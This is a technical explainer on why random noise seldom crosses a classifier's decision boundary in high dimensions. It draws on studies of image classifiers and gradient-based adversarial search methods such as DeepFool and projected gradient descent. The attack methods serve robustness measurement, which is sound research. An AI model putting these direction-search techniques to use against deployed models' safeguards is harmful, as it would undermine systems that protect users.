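# Random and directed perturbations: why random noise often fails to reach a decision boundary, and what finds it

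## Decision boundaries and the chance that a random step crosses one

A classifier is a model that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one answer from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "aeroplane". The model receives the photograph as a list of numbers. A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high has three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total, so it is a single point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions, at least one for each answer, and its decision boundary is the set of points where the answer changes. The idea also applies to models that are not classifiers. A language model, for instance, has a boundary wherever its behaviour switches between answering and refusing.

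A perturbation is a change to an input or to the numbers inside a model. In many tests of machine-learning models, the tester perturbs an input slightly, runs the model again and checks whether the answer changes. Researchers use such tests to measure how robust an image classifier is, guess whether an example was in the training data, detect tampered images, estimate how often a system fails and flag harmful prompts. Each run of the model on one input is a query, and the amount of computation a test needs depends on the number of queries.

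The easiest way to choose a perturbation is at random, since that requires no knowledge of the model. An adversarial perturbation is instead chosen so that a small change alters the model's answer. For geometric reasons, random perturbations in spaces with thousands of dimensions usually leave the answer unchanged, even when they are many times longer than an adversarial perturbation that changes it.

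### Boundary distance, and two kinds of stability

The length of a perturbation here means its Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of its squared values. If each of the 3,072 values in a small image changes by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the perturbation has length 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.55. Many small changes can therefore add up to a fairly long step.

Suppose the input is a point in two dimensions and the decision boundary is a vertical line to its right. The classifier labels points to the left of the line "cat" and points to the right "aeroplane". The shortest path from the input to the boundary is perpendicular to the line. The length of this path is the boundary distance, r, and its direction is the boundary's normal. A perturbation shorter than r stays on the cat side whichever way it points, but whether a longer one crosses depends on its direction.

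A tester who perturbs an input may want to know r, which determines whether any change up to a certain size flips the answer, or the crossing probability p, the chance that one randomly drawn perturbation of a given size flips it. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gives each its own definition. A classifier is ε-stable at an input if no perturbation of length up to ε changes its answer there, and ε-stable *with confidence υ* if a random perturbation from that range leaves the answer unchanged with probability at least υ. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) makes much the same distinction for whole sets of images, under the names adversarial robustness and corruption robustness.

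Whether p or r is the better measure depends on the source of the perturbation. p is relevant to grain from a camera sensor, which is random, and r is relevant to tampering, because a tamperer picks the direction. Problems arise when a tester measures p but reports the result as if it were r.

### A random step towards a flat boundary

Suppose the boundary near the input is flat, meaning that it is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more. This is exactly true for a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. With weights w and threshold b, the boundary is the set of points where w·x = b. Its normal runs along w, and the distance from an input x to the boundary is r = |w·x − b| / ‖w‖.

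Now add a perturbation v of length L, and split it into a component along the normal and a remainder that runs parallel to the boundary. The remainder brings the input no closer to the boundary, however long it is. The answer therefore changes exactly when the component along the normal, pointing towards the boundary, is greater than r. If θ is the angle between v and the normal, the condition is

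L cos θ > r.

An aimed step has θ = 0, so it crosses the boundary if its length exceeds r. For a step in a random direction, the chance of crossing depends on how large L cos θ tends to be.

Turn the coordinate axes so that the first one runs along the normal. A random direction favours no axis, so the turn makes no difference to the probabilities, and the component in question is now just the first of v's d coordinates. Its mean is zero, because v and −v are equally likely. For its spread, note that the squares of all d coordinates add up to L². By symmetry each coordinate contributes the same amount on average, L²/d. The standard deviation of the component along the normal is therefore

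L/√d.

Most of the results below follow from that √d. In two dimensions, the component of a random step along the normal, towards the boundary or away from it, is typically about 70 per cent of the step's length. In 3,072 dimensions, √d is 55.4 and the typical share is under 2 per cent, so nearly all of the step runs parallel to the boundary.

When d is large, a single coordinate of a random direction follows the bell curve closely, and so

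p ≈ Φ(−r√d / L),

where Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. However long the step, p never exceeds one half, because half of all directions point away from a flat boundary. Below that ceiling, everything depends on how L compares with r√d. A step of length 10r crosses 47 per cent of the time in the plane. In 100 dimensions the same step, still ten times longer than it needs to be, crosses about 16 per cent of the time, and in 1,000 dimensions about 0.08 per cent.

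The same shrinkage affects pictures of decision boundaries, which are usually two-dimensional slices through the input space. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of research on adversarial robustness, shows a slice along two random directions in which the boundary is very far from the data point, and describes this as the normal case for networks that handle high-dimensional data. Even a flat boundary produces this effect. A random plane through the input captures on average only 2/d of the squared length of the normal, so the boundary typically appears about r√(d/2) away in the slice. For a 3,072-number image that is about 39r, so the plot is accurate for the slice but greatly overstates r if read as the distance to the nearest boundary point.

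### Why the probability falls exponentially with dimension

Sutton and colleagues proved a version of this result that does not lean on the bell-curve approximation. Their Theorem 1 concerns an input at distance r from a flat boundary and a tester who draws points uniformly from the ball of radius δ around it, with δ at least r. The chance of landing on the far side obeys

p ≤ ½ (1 − r²/δ²)^(d/2).

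In high dimensions, almost every random draw from a solid ball of radius δ has length close to δ, so the draws are hardly shorter than steps of fixed length δ. The part of the ball within 0.99δ of the centre holds 0.99^d of its volume, which is less than one part in ten trillion for d = 3,072.

The bound above follows from a short geometric argument. The points that change the answer form a cap, the slice of the ball beyond the boundary. By Pythagoras, every point of the cap lies within √(δ² − r²) of the point where the normal meets the boundary, so the cap fits inside half of a ball of that radius centered there. The volume of a ball in d dimensions grows as the d-th power of its radius, so the cap's share of the original ball is at most half of (√(δ² − r²)/δ)^d.

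Each extra dimension thus multiplies the bound by √(1 − r²/δ²). For δ = 10r that factor is 0.995, so one dimension lowers the bound by only half a per cent, but 1,000 dimensions divide it by about 150. With 3,072 dimensions the bound is about 1 in 10 million. The true probability is about a seventh of that, because the half-ball is larger than the cap it encloses.

### Gaussian noise, and where the dimension goes

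Testers more often use Gaussian noise, which adds to every coordinate an independent random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For a flat boundary the calculation is then easier still. The component of Gaussian noise along any fixed direction is itself normal with standard deviation σ, exactly and in any number of dimensions, so

p = Φ(−r/σ).

Ford and colleagues rearrange the same relation to give the distance in terms of the error rate, r = −σΦ⁻¹(p). This formula does not contain d, which seems to contradict Theorem 1, where d appears in the exponent.

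In Theorem 1, the total length of the noise stays at δ as d grows, so the amount per coordinate shrinks. With Gaussian noise, the amount per coordinate stays at σ, so the total length grows as σ√d. This growth exactly offsets the 1/√d factor by which a random direction's component toward the boundary shrinks. Substituting L = σ√d into the earlier formula Φ(−r√d/L) gives Φ(−r/σ), and substituting δ = σ√d into Theorem 1 gives a bound that settles near ½e^(−r²/2σ²) instead of falling to zero. Sutton and colleagues remark that Gaussian noise behaves much like noise from a ball, and add in a parenthesis that the ball's radius grows with √d.

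Ford and colleagues give an example that shows why it matters that the formula omits the dimension, d. If a linear classifier misclassifies 1 per cent of noisy copies of an image when σ = 0.1, the formula puts the nearest error at distance r = 0.23. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 from the original, which is closer than the nearest error. In 3,072 dimensions, it would be 5.54 away, more than twenty times as far as the nearest error. The error rate, σ and r are the same in both cases, but the noise is longer in 3,072 dimensions, so there is a larger gap between the length of random noise that produces this error rate and the length of an aimed step that reaches the nearest error.

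A third possibility is that r shrinks as d grows. Sutton and colleagues modelled this with two classes that fill the two halves of a ball and meet along the flat face between them. In high dimensions, most of a half-ball's volume lies close to its flat face, so a typical point there has an r of order 1/√d. Noise of fixed length has a component of the same order along the normal, so the chance of crossing stays above a positive constant however large d becomes. If a gap of fixed width separates the halves, the probability again falls exponentially. They conclude that random testing misses the weakness because of the margin between typical data and the boundary, even though a margin is normally desirable in a classifier.

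In all three cases, p depends on the ratio L/(r√d). As the dimension grows, p stays constant if the ratio does and falls sharply if the ratio shrinks. To interpret a report that a model "withstood random noise", readers need to know whether the noise had a fixed length or a fixed size per coordinate.

### A worked example with 3,072 numbers

A 32 × 32 colour image has d = 3,072 dimensions, so √d = 55.4. If its boundary distance is r, a random step of length 10r has a component perpendicular to the boundary with standard deviation 10r/55.4, or 0.18r. To cross, that component must exceed r, which is 5.54 standard deviations. Under the normal approximation, the chance is 1.5 in 100 million. (The exact chance for a step of fixed length is 1.4 in 100 million; the approximation is slightly inaccurate this far into the tail.) A step of length √d·r, or about 55r, crosses 16 per cent of the time,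 because r is then only one standard deviation.

| Length of random step | Standard deviations needed | Chance of crossing, p | Queries for a 95% chance of at least one crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10r | 5.54 | 1.5 in 100 million | 200 million |
| 15r | 3.70 | 1.1 in 10,000 | 27,000 |
| 20r | 2.77 | 0.28% | 1,100 |
| 30r | 1.85 | 3.2% | 93 |
| 55r | 1.00 | 16% | 19 |

The crossing probability p rises steeply with step size. Doubling the step from 10r to 20r makes a crossing nearly 190,000 times more likely. A tester who finds no errors at one noise level can therefore find some in an afternoon at a modestly higher level, so seeing no crossings at one level is weak evidence about the next.

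Longer random steps sometimes work, but they may have to be long enough to visibly degrade the image. If r = 0.23, as in the example from Ford and colleagues, and colour values run from 0 to 1, a random step of length 55r moves each value by about 0.23, which covers the picture in heavy grain. An aimed step just long enough to cross the boundary would move each value by about 0.004 if its length were spread evenly over the image. That is roughly one level out of the 256 that an ordinary image file can store. A change of answer under heavy grain is much less surprising than one under such a small change, and it is weak evidence about whether a one-level change can alter the answer.

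A tester who knew the normal would need only one query, with a step slightly longer than r. For a linear classifier, the normal is also the gradient of the score, which is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the score fastest. Reading a gradient requires white-box access, which means access to the model's parameters. With label-only access, the tester receives the model's final answer but no score or gradient, and has to work out a direction from many such answers. Direction search is any procedure that uses gradients or earlier answers to choose where to perturb next. A method is boundary-aware if it uses an estimate of the boundary's position, orientation or distance to choose or interpret perturbations.

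### From probability to queries

The last column of the table comes from a short calculation. If one draw crosses with probability p, then N independent draws all fail to cross with probability (1 − p)^N. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one crossing, that quantity must fall to 0.05. When p is small this happens at N = ln(20)/p, and ln(20) is 2.996, so the tester needs about 3/p queries. (At p = 16 per cent the rule gives 19 and the exact answer is 18, so even there it does little harm.)

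At a thousand queries a second, a computer can make two hundred million queries in a little over two days. This gives a 95 per cent chance of at least one crossing, for one image, with a step ten times longer than necessary. Sutton and colleagues conclude more generally that the number of random samples needed to expect even one change of answer grows exponentially with the dimension. As their theorem requires, this holds when r and the length of the noise both stay fixed as the dimension grows. It does not hold for Gaussian noise with a fixed σ. There are also ways to estimate a very small p that take less computation than waiting for a crossing.

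The same equation also gives a probable upper limit on p when a tester makes N draws and none of them crosses. If p were larger than 3/N, at least one draw would cross at least 95 per cent of the time, so p is probably below 3/N. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials with more than 30 participants in which nobody suffered a suspected side effect, and adds that zero recorded events do not show that the drug never causes it. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require drug-safety staff to use the rule in that situation. Similarly, a tester of classifiers who reports "1,000 random perturbations, no change" has shown that p is probably below 0.3 per cent.

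### Why a run without crossings does not bound r

An upper limit on p gives a lower limit on r only with an assumption about the boundary's shape. Suppose the boundary is flat and the noise is Gaussian. If none of 1,000 draws crosses the boundary, p is probably below 0.003, so r is probably at least 2.75σ. In 3,072 dimensions, the length L of the noise is about 55.4σ, so this lower limit is only about L/20. More queries help very little. A million draws without a crossing raise the limit to about L/12, which is less than double the distance for a thousand times as many draws.

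If the boundary isn't flat, p can be almost anything from 0 to 1 for the same boundary distance r, and the ceiling of one half no longer holds. For example, if the only inputs with a different answer form a small round pocket of radius r/2, whose nearest point is at distance r from the image, a random draw from the surrounding ball of radius 10r lands in the pocket with probability (1/20)^3,072, or about 1 in 10^3,997. Random testing would in practice never find the pocket, but a step slightly longer than r, aimed at it, would land inside. If the boundary is instead a sphere of radius r around the image, every step longer than r crosses it, and p is 1.

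If a step of length L crosses the boundary, then r is at most L, whatever the boundary's shape. Misses don't give a similar lower bound, because r can be close to zero however many steps miss.

One result relating p to distance holds for error regions of any shape, but it does not bound r. Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to show that if noise lands in the error region with probability p, below one half, then at least half of all noisy copies of the image lie within −σΦ⁻¹(p) of that region. The bound is exact when the boundary is flat. With p = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error. These distances are measured from the noisy copies, which are each about 5.54 away from the original image. The original could be much closer to an error than 0.23, or much further away.

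How well the flat-boundary formulas apply to a real classifier depends on how much its decision boundary curves near the input. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, showed that low curvature is enough for a classifier to withstand random noise in high dimensions, even when a small adversarial perturbation defeats it.

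## Image classifiers: the distance to the boundary in random and in chosen directions

If a boundary is flat, a random step in d dimensions has to be roughly √d times as long as one aimed straight at the boundary to have a fair chance of crossing it. Neural networks that classify images have curved boundaries, so only measurement can show whether this ratio holds for them. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard compared the two lengths in *Robustness of classifiers*. They also studied intermediate cases, in which they chose a subspace at random and searched within it for the shortest step that crosses the boundary.

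### Searching inside a random slice of the input space

Suppose a tester draws m directions at random and then searches all their combinations for the shortest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. These combinations form an m-dimensional subspace of the input space. Fawzi and his colleagues call the result semi-random noise, because the subspace is random but the direction within it is found by search. The subspace is a single random line when m = 1 and the whole input space when m = d, in which case the search returns the boundary distance r.

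For a flat boundary, the best direction inside the slice is the shadow that the normal casts on it. If the normal has length 1 and its shadow has length c, a step of length t along the shadow carries the input ct towards the boundary, so it crosses once t exceeds r/c. On average the squared length of the normal divides equally among the d perpendicular directions of the input space. The slice holds m of them, so c is close to √(m/d) and the distance inside the slice is about

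r√(d/m).

For a single line, c varies widely between draws. In 3,072 dimensions, half of all random lines through the input do not meet a flat boundary within a distance of 82r in either direction. When m is in the hundreds, c hardly varies, and the constants in the theorem bound the distance to within about 15 per cent of r√(d/m).

The ratio is √(d/m), so searching even a thin slice helps a great deal. With m = 0.01d it is √100 = 10, whatever the dimension d. For an image of 3,072 numbers, this means drawing 31 random directions and searching their combinations for the one that crosses the boundary at about 10r. A single random step of length 10r has only a 1.4 in 100 million chance of crossing. The whole gain comes from the search, because the 31 directions are themselves random.

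### How much a boundary may bend

The same ratio holds for a curved boundary if the curvature is small enough. *Robustness of classifiers* measures curvature using the largest ball that touches the boundary between two classes at each point and lies entirely on one side. The radius of curvature R is the smallest radius of these balls over both sides and all points, and the curvature κ is 1/R. Balls of any size fit against a flat boundary, so its curvature is zero.

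The theorem requires κr to be at most 0.2 × m/d divided by a constant of at least 1. R must therefore be at least 500 times r when m = 0.01d, and more than 15,000 times r for a single random direction in 3,072 dimensions.

The requirement is strict because a random search meets the boundary far from its nearest point. Over a sideways distance s, a surface with radius of curvature R departs from flat by about s²/2R. A search in a random slice travels about r√(d/m), mostly sideways, so the boundary may have departed from flat by about r²d/(2mR) where the search would meet it. The flat estimate stays roughly correct only if this departure is small compared with r, which requires R to be large compared with rd/(2m).

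Fawzi and his colleagues measured the ratio on four networks, using 1,000 images and a new random slice for each. Two were LeNets, small early networks, one for MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and one for CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes). The other two, VGG-F and VGG-19, classify the larger photographs of ImageNet into 1,000 classes. For slices with m = d/100, where a flat boundary gives a ratio of 10, the average ratios were 10.5, 11.0, 10.4 and 10.4. For slices with larger m, the average was never more than 6 per cent above the value for a flat boundary.

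The measurements go no lower than m = d/100, which is about 31 dimensions for CIFAR-10 and 1,500 for ImageNet. For a single random direction, *Robustness of classifiers* gives one example, a photograph of a cauliflower that VGG-F labels "artichoke" after noise of roughly 400 times the boundary distance. The evidence on curvature is also indirect, because κ was too hard to estimate in high dimensions and the paper plots two-dimensional sections instead. The boundary looked nearly flat in these sections, except where the regions of different classes met at a corner.

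A search can also succeed in a slice that isn't random. In another demonstration, the permitted changes were combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes, which made d/m 228. The search found a combination that was too faint to see but made the network classify the image as "pineapple".

### Random noise measured against a known attack

Sutton and colleagues tested purely random noise on a larger scale, using CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), six classes of German traffic signs, and ImageNet. For the first three, they trained a separate small convolutional network to distinguish each pair of classes. For ImageNet, they used two ready-made networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, and 20,480 images.

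They first attacked each correctly classified image along the gradient of the network's error at that image. They tried 256 evenly spaced perturbation lengths from 0 to 5 and called the shortest one that changed the network's answer ε. If none of the lengths changed the answer, they counted the image as not open to attack. For each of the other images, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball of radius δε, with δ set to 1, 2, 5 and 10. They counted an image as changed by noise if any of the 2,000 draws changed the answer.

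The table gives results on test images, which were not used to train the networks. For the first three datasets, each figure is a median over pairs of neighbouring classes. The noise rows give shares of the images that were open to attack.

| | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs | ImageNet, ResNet50 | ImageNet, VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers per image | 3,072 | 784 | 2,700 | 150,528 | 150,528 |
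| Open to attack | 89.96% | 53.01% | 77.00% | 94.2% | 97.07% |
| Changed by noise, δ = 2 | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% | almost none | almost none |
| Changed by noise, δ = 5 | 2.57% | 13.35% | 5.1% | almost none | almost none |
| Changed by noise, δ = 10 | 40.57% | 57.43% | 36.07% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

The ImageNet figures also use 2,000 draws per image. On CIFAR-10, a search using one gradient and at most 256 queries crossed the boundary for nine images in ten. A random search using eight times as many queries, with noise vectors five times as long, crossed it for about one in forty of those images.

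The CIFAR-10 medians cover nine of the 45 pairs of classes. Over all 45, the median at δ = 10 is about 29 per cent, and pairs range from 5 per cent (deer and horse) to 59 per cent (dog and truck). Many of the noisy inputs are also not valid images, because Sutton and colleagues did not clip the noise to the permitted range of colour values. For one picture of a cat, a draw at δ = 10 moved a value by 1.83 on a scale from 0 to 1.

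One proposed explanation for why noise did so little on ImageNet is that its images have far more dimensions. The smaller effect fits the theory, but the ImageNet networks also differ from the others in size, training and number of classes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dimension.

### Why the noise did better than a flat boundary allows

The low figures in the table support the theory, but the 40 per cent figure is much higher than the theory predicts. If ε were equal to r and the boundary were flat, 2,000 draws should change about 3 images in 100,000 at δ = 10 and fewer than one in 10^20 at δ = 5.

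The most likely explanation is that many of the attacks were longer than necessary. Each attack follows a straight line in the direction of the gradient at the original image. If the gradient changes direction along that line, some other direction reaches the boundary in a shorter distance, so ε is only an upper bound on r. In that case, noise ten times as long as ε is more than ten times as long as r.

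A perturbation shorter than r cannot change the classifier's answer, so any crossing at δ = 1 proves that ε was longer than r. This happened for 0.26 per cent of the attackable test images of birds and cats, and for 1.84 per cent of those for one pair of traffic signs.

For the rest, this is an inference, but the flat-boundary formula shows how large the error would have to be to make it wrong. With 2,000 draws, a tester has an even chance of at least one crossing when p is about 3.5 in 10,000, which happens when r is 3.4 times the standard deviation of the noise along the normal. The last column below gives the ratio ε/r at which an image would have that even chance.

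| δ | Flat boundary, if ε = r | Measured on CIFAR-10 | Ratio ε/r needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | effectively 0 | 0.17% | 8.2 |
| 5 | effectively 0 | 2.57% | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.003% | 40.57% | 1.6 |

The measurements would fit if roughly four attacks in ten were at least 1.6 times too long, one in forty at least 3.3 times and a very few at least 8 times. That spread is believable for a method that tries a single direction. On ImageNet, the attacks on the 2.5 per cent would have to be about 11 times too long. The spacing of the trial lengths could explain some of these. The shortest non-zero length was about 0.02, so an image much closer to the boundary would still receive an ε of 0.02.

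Sutton and colleagues describe two images individually. For the cat, ε was 1.94, and 83 of the 2,000 draws at δ = 10 changed the answer. If the boundary were flat, that rate would put it about 0.61 away, less than a third of ε. For an aeroplane, ε was 0.39 and four draws changed the answer, which would put a flat boundary about 0.20 away. A stronger attack on the two images could check these distances, but the experiment did not include one.

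Curvature could also raise the rate if the boundary bends around the image, and a gentle bend would be enough. If R were about 130r in every direction, the boundary would come forward by 0.39r over a sideways distance of 10r, which would give 2,000 draws an even chance. But such a bend would also have shortened the distances in *Robustness of classifiers*. In a random slice of 31 dimensions, the search would have met the boundary at about 8r, whereas the actual distance on CIFAR-10 was 11r. This makes overlong attacks the better explanation, though it doesn't rule out curvature, because the two experiments used different networks.

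### Training on noisy images

If random noise seldom reaches the boundary, training a network on noisy images should do little to push the boundary away. Sutton and colleagues tested this on nine pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, adding fresh noise to every image each time it was used in training. In one series, they shifted each colour value by a random amount between −a and a, where a was 0.1, 0.5 or 1. In another, they drew noise of about the same total length from a ball and got very similar results.

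With a = 1, the median accuracy on test images fell from 95.80 to 84.00 per cent, and the median share of correctly classified images that were open to attack rose from 89.96 to 97.13 per cent. The average length of a successful attack changed little and in no consistent direction. Its median over the nine pairs was 0.83 without noise, 0.59 with a = 0.1 and 1.05 with a = 1. Sutton and colleagues warn that even the increase in length at a = 1 may be misleading, because a less accurate network misclassifies images close to the boundary, and misclassified images are excluded from the average.

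The flat-boundary formula explains why the effect is weak. With a = 0.1 the noise has a total length of about 3.2, nearly four times that of the typical attack, but its standard deviation along any one direction is only 0.058. A boundary 0.83 away is therefore 14 standard deviations off, so practically no noisy copy lands on the wrong side and training on them doesn't move the boundary. With a = 1 the standard deviation is 0.58 and about 7 per cent of noisy copies would cross, but noise that strong is enough to ruin much of the picture.

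### A model in which random noise does find the weakness

Random noise does reach the decision boundary in the model of two half-balls that meet along their flat faces, where the typical distance to the boundary shrinks like 1/√d as the dimension d grows. Sutton and colleagues simulated this model with 10,000 points and 10,000 perturbations, and the share of changed answers stayed roughly constant as d increased.

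In high dimensions, a point's distance from the flat face and the noise's component towards it both follow bell curves with widths proportional to 1/√d, where d is the dimension, so the share of answers that the noise changes approaches a limit that doesn't depend on d. For balls of radius 1 and noise of length δ, the limit is arctan(δ)/π. Noise a tenth as long as the radius changes about 3 per cent of answers, and noise half as long changes about 15 per cent.

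This no longer holds if even a narrow gap separates the half-balls. If each flat face lies 0.05 from the boundary, the bound on the probability that random noise of length 0.5 in 3,072 dimensions crosses the boundary is about 1 in 20 million.

The √d ratio still holds in the counter-model, where an aimed step is about √d times shorter than a random step with a fair chance of crossing. Random noise succeeds there because the typical point is so close to the boundary that even √d times its distance is a moderate length. This cannot explain the 40 per cent on CIFAR-10, because the length of the noise added to each image was proportional to the length of its own attack. A closer boundary would have shortened both.

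### Fifty perpendicular ways to the boundary

Since random noise mostly failed to reach the boundary, Sutton and colleagues infer that the boundary passes close to an image in only one or a few directions. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) counted such directions and found many more.

Paiton and colleagues used a greedy search. For each image, an optimiser uses the network's gradients to look for the shortest perturbation that changes the network's answer and keeps every colour value within range. It then looks for the shortest one perpendicular to the first, and continues until it has 50, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Because the optimiser can miss a shorter solution, each length is an upper limit. An earlier method for counting such directions instead clipped out-of-range values after the search, which tilts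 the vectors. When Paiton and colleagues repeated its steps on 100 images of digits, no two vectors remained exactly perpendicular.

The main experiment used 100 CIFAR-10 test images and two network designs, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70. One network of each design was trained normally, and the other was trained adversarially, meaning that its training images included adversarial examples, here with perturbations of size 0.5. The counts below come from the accuracies that Paiton and colleagues list for each network at several perturbation lengths. Each count is the number of the 100 images for which a perturbation of at most the given length reached the boundary.

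| Length | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

The search found 50 perpendicular directions for every image. The distance to the boundary grew less than proportionally with the number of directions, and most of the growth came in the first few. For the ordinary network, even perturbations along the 50th direction were hard to see.

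To check whether the boundary was far away between these directions, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions inside each subspace that the vectors span and located the boundary along each by repeatedly halving the search interval. In most cases the distance to the boundary rose smoothly with the number of dimensions and varied little between the axes, though in some images the boundary was much further away between two axes than along either. These results exclude directions that went outside the permitted range of colour values before reaching a boundary. At least 40 per cent of the directions remained for the ordinary network and 60 per cent for the adversarially trained one.

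The number of directions found depends on the dataset. On MNIST, where most pixels are at or near the end of their range, the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95 per cent of the images.

### Sharp bends in a few directions

Flat boundaries could not produce 50 such directions. With only one flat boundary, the first perturbation would run along its normal, and every direction at right angles to that would run parallel to the boundary and never reach it. A ten-class network has nine boundaries between the correct class and the others, so if all nine were flat, an exact search would find at most nine directions.

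The bends must also be sharp. Suppose the nearest boundary point is at distance r = 0.1 from the image, and the same boundary crosses a perpendicular direction at distance 0.25. The boundary then bends toward the image by 0.1 over a sideways distance of 0.25, which implies a radius of curvature of about 0.3, or 3r. The theorem in *Robustness of classifiers* requires a radius of at least 500r even for m = 0.01d. Yet the measured distances in random slices follow √(d/m) closely. This is possible because the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the sharp bends may be confined to a small set of directions that a random slice barely includes.

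Measurements of curvature support this reading. At each boundary point, Paiton and colleagues calculated the principal curvatures, which describe how strongly the boundary bends along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The curvatures were notably larger within the subspaces that the search had found than within random subspaces. At every point, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others.

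A random step has a small component in every direction, so its chance of crossing depends on the average of all the curvatures. In the networks with ordinary training, that average tended to be negative near the image. On balance the boundary curves away, which should make random crossings rarer than with a flat boundary. This is a second reason to doubt that curvature explains the 40 per cent at δ = 10, though again the curvature was measured on different networks.

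Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images and flattened it. A perturbation of length 0.5 or less in the first direction changed the answer for all 100 images with ordinary training, but for only 28 with adversarial training. The distance to the boundary also varied less between directions within each subspace. The flattening was strongest close to the images and much weaker in random subspaces. The training method affected both distance and curvature far more than the network's design or accuracy did. Unlike random noise, adversarial perturbations produce inputs on the wrong side of the boundary throughout training, so training on them tends to move the boundary.

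### Why random steps still miss

Fifty perpendicular directions and their combinations form a subspace that contains an enormous set of perturbations but has only 50 of the 3,072 dimensions. On average, a random direction has 50/3,072, or 1.6 per cent, of its squared length inside the subspace, which corresponds to 13 per cent of its length. The share hardly varies between draws. By a standard bound on random projections, the chance that a random direction lies within 45 degrees of the subspace is less than 1 in 10^400.

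Suppose that the boundary is at distance r in every direction inside the subspace, and that the other 3,022 directions have no effect. A random step then crosses the boundary when its component inside the subspace exceeds r, which happens at a length of about 8r. At half that length, the component would have to be twice its typical size, which has a probability of less than 1 in 10^18. Noise at five times the boundary distance would therefore almost never cross the boundary, even with 50 close directions, so the failures at δ = 5 cannot show that only a few directions are close.

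In this idealised case, noise at ten times the boundary distance would cross almost every time, because 50 close directions are easier to hit than one. Such images could have contributed to the 40 per cent. Most images are probably not like this, because a search in a random 31-dimensional slice would then have found the boundary within 8r, and the measured average was 11r. In the networks that Paiton and colleagues studied, the boundary is also further away in the later directions than in the first. If it were 0.25 away throughout the subspace except at its nearest point, 0.1 away, a random step would need a length of about 2 to cross it, twenty times the length of the shortest directed step.

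As the boundary comes close in more directions, the random step needed to reach it shortens only slowly, because the share of a random step's length that lies in a k-dimensional subspace grows as √(k/d). Even if the boundary were close in 768 perpendicular directions, a quarter of the input's d dimensions, a random step would still have to be twice as long as an aimed one.

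## Finding the direction with gradients or with labels alone

In 3,072 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the boundary's normal is typically only 0.018. Direction search raises that cosine. A tester with white-box access can calculate a good direction from the network's gradients in a few dozen passes. If the tester can see only labels, it has to estimate one from the labels returned by its queries, which takes dozens to more than a million queries, depending on the method.

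### Stepping to where a flat boundary would be

An image classifier gives each class a score and returns the class with the highest. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses these scores to estimate where the boundary lies. Suppose the classifier returns "cat". For each other class, DeepFool divides the gap between the cat score and that class's score by the length of the gap's gradient. If the gradient were constant, the result would be the distance to the nearest point where the two scores are equal. For a linear classifier with two classes, it is exactly the boundary distance r.

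DeepFool then steps towards the class with the smallest quotient. If "aeroplane" trails "cat" by 2 points and the gradient of that gap has length 4, the estimated distance is 0.5. If "dog" trails by 3 points but the gradient of its gap has length 10, the estimated distance is 0.3, so DeepFool steps 0.3 towards "dog", although "aeroplane" has the higher score.

For a linear classifier, this first step reaches the nearest boundary point. In a neural network the gradient changes along the way, so DeepFool recalculates all the distances at the new point and steps again until the network's answer changes. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. The length of the perturbation it finds is therefore an upper bound on r.

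Recalculating the gradient shortens the perturbation. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method, which computes one direction from the gradient at the original image and follows it until the answer changes. The single direction's median perturbation was 2.1 times as long as DeepFool's on CIFAR-10 and up to 4.3 times as long on ImageNet. This supports the explanation that the perturbations in many of Sutton and colleagues' single-gradient attacks were too long. The comparison is not exact, because the networks differ and the fast gradient sign method usually keeps only the sign of each gradient component, which lengthens the perturbation further.

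Projected gradient descent instead fixes a length ε and searches for a perturbation of at most that length that changes the network's answer. The loss is a number that grows as the network's scores become more wrong, and each step uses its gradient to move the image a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If the image is then more than ε from the original, the method moves it back to the nearest point within ε, which for Euclidean length means shrinking the perturbation to length ε. After a few dozen steps, the tester checks the answer. A changed answer proves that r is at most ε, but the search can miss errors, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that r is larger than ε.

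### When the gradient misleads

The loss of a neural network has many local maxima, and a search that climbs to one of them can miss an error elsewhere. Testers therefore repeat the search from several random starting points. Random noise only sets where each search starts, and the gradient supplies the direction. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) examined the maxima for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The maxima were far apart but had similar losses, with no extreme outliers in 100,000 restarts. For those networks, a few restarts would find nearly as large a loss as many thousands.

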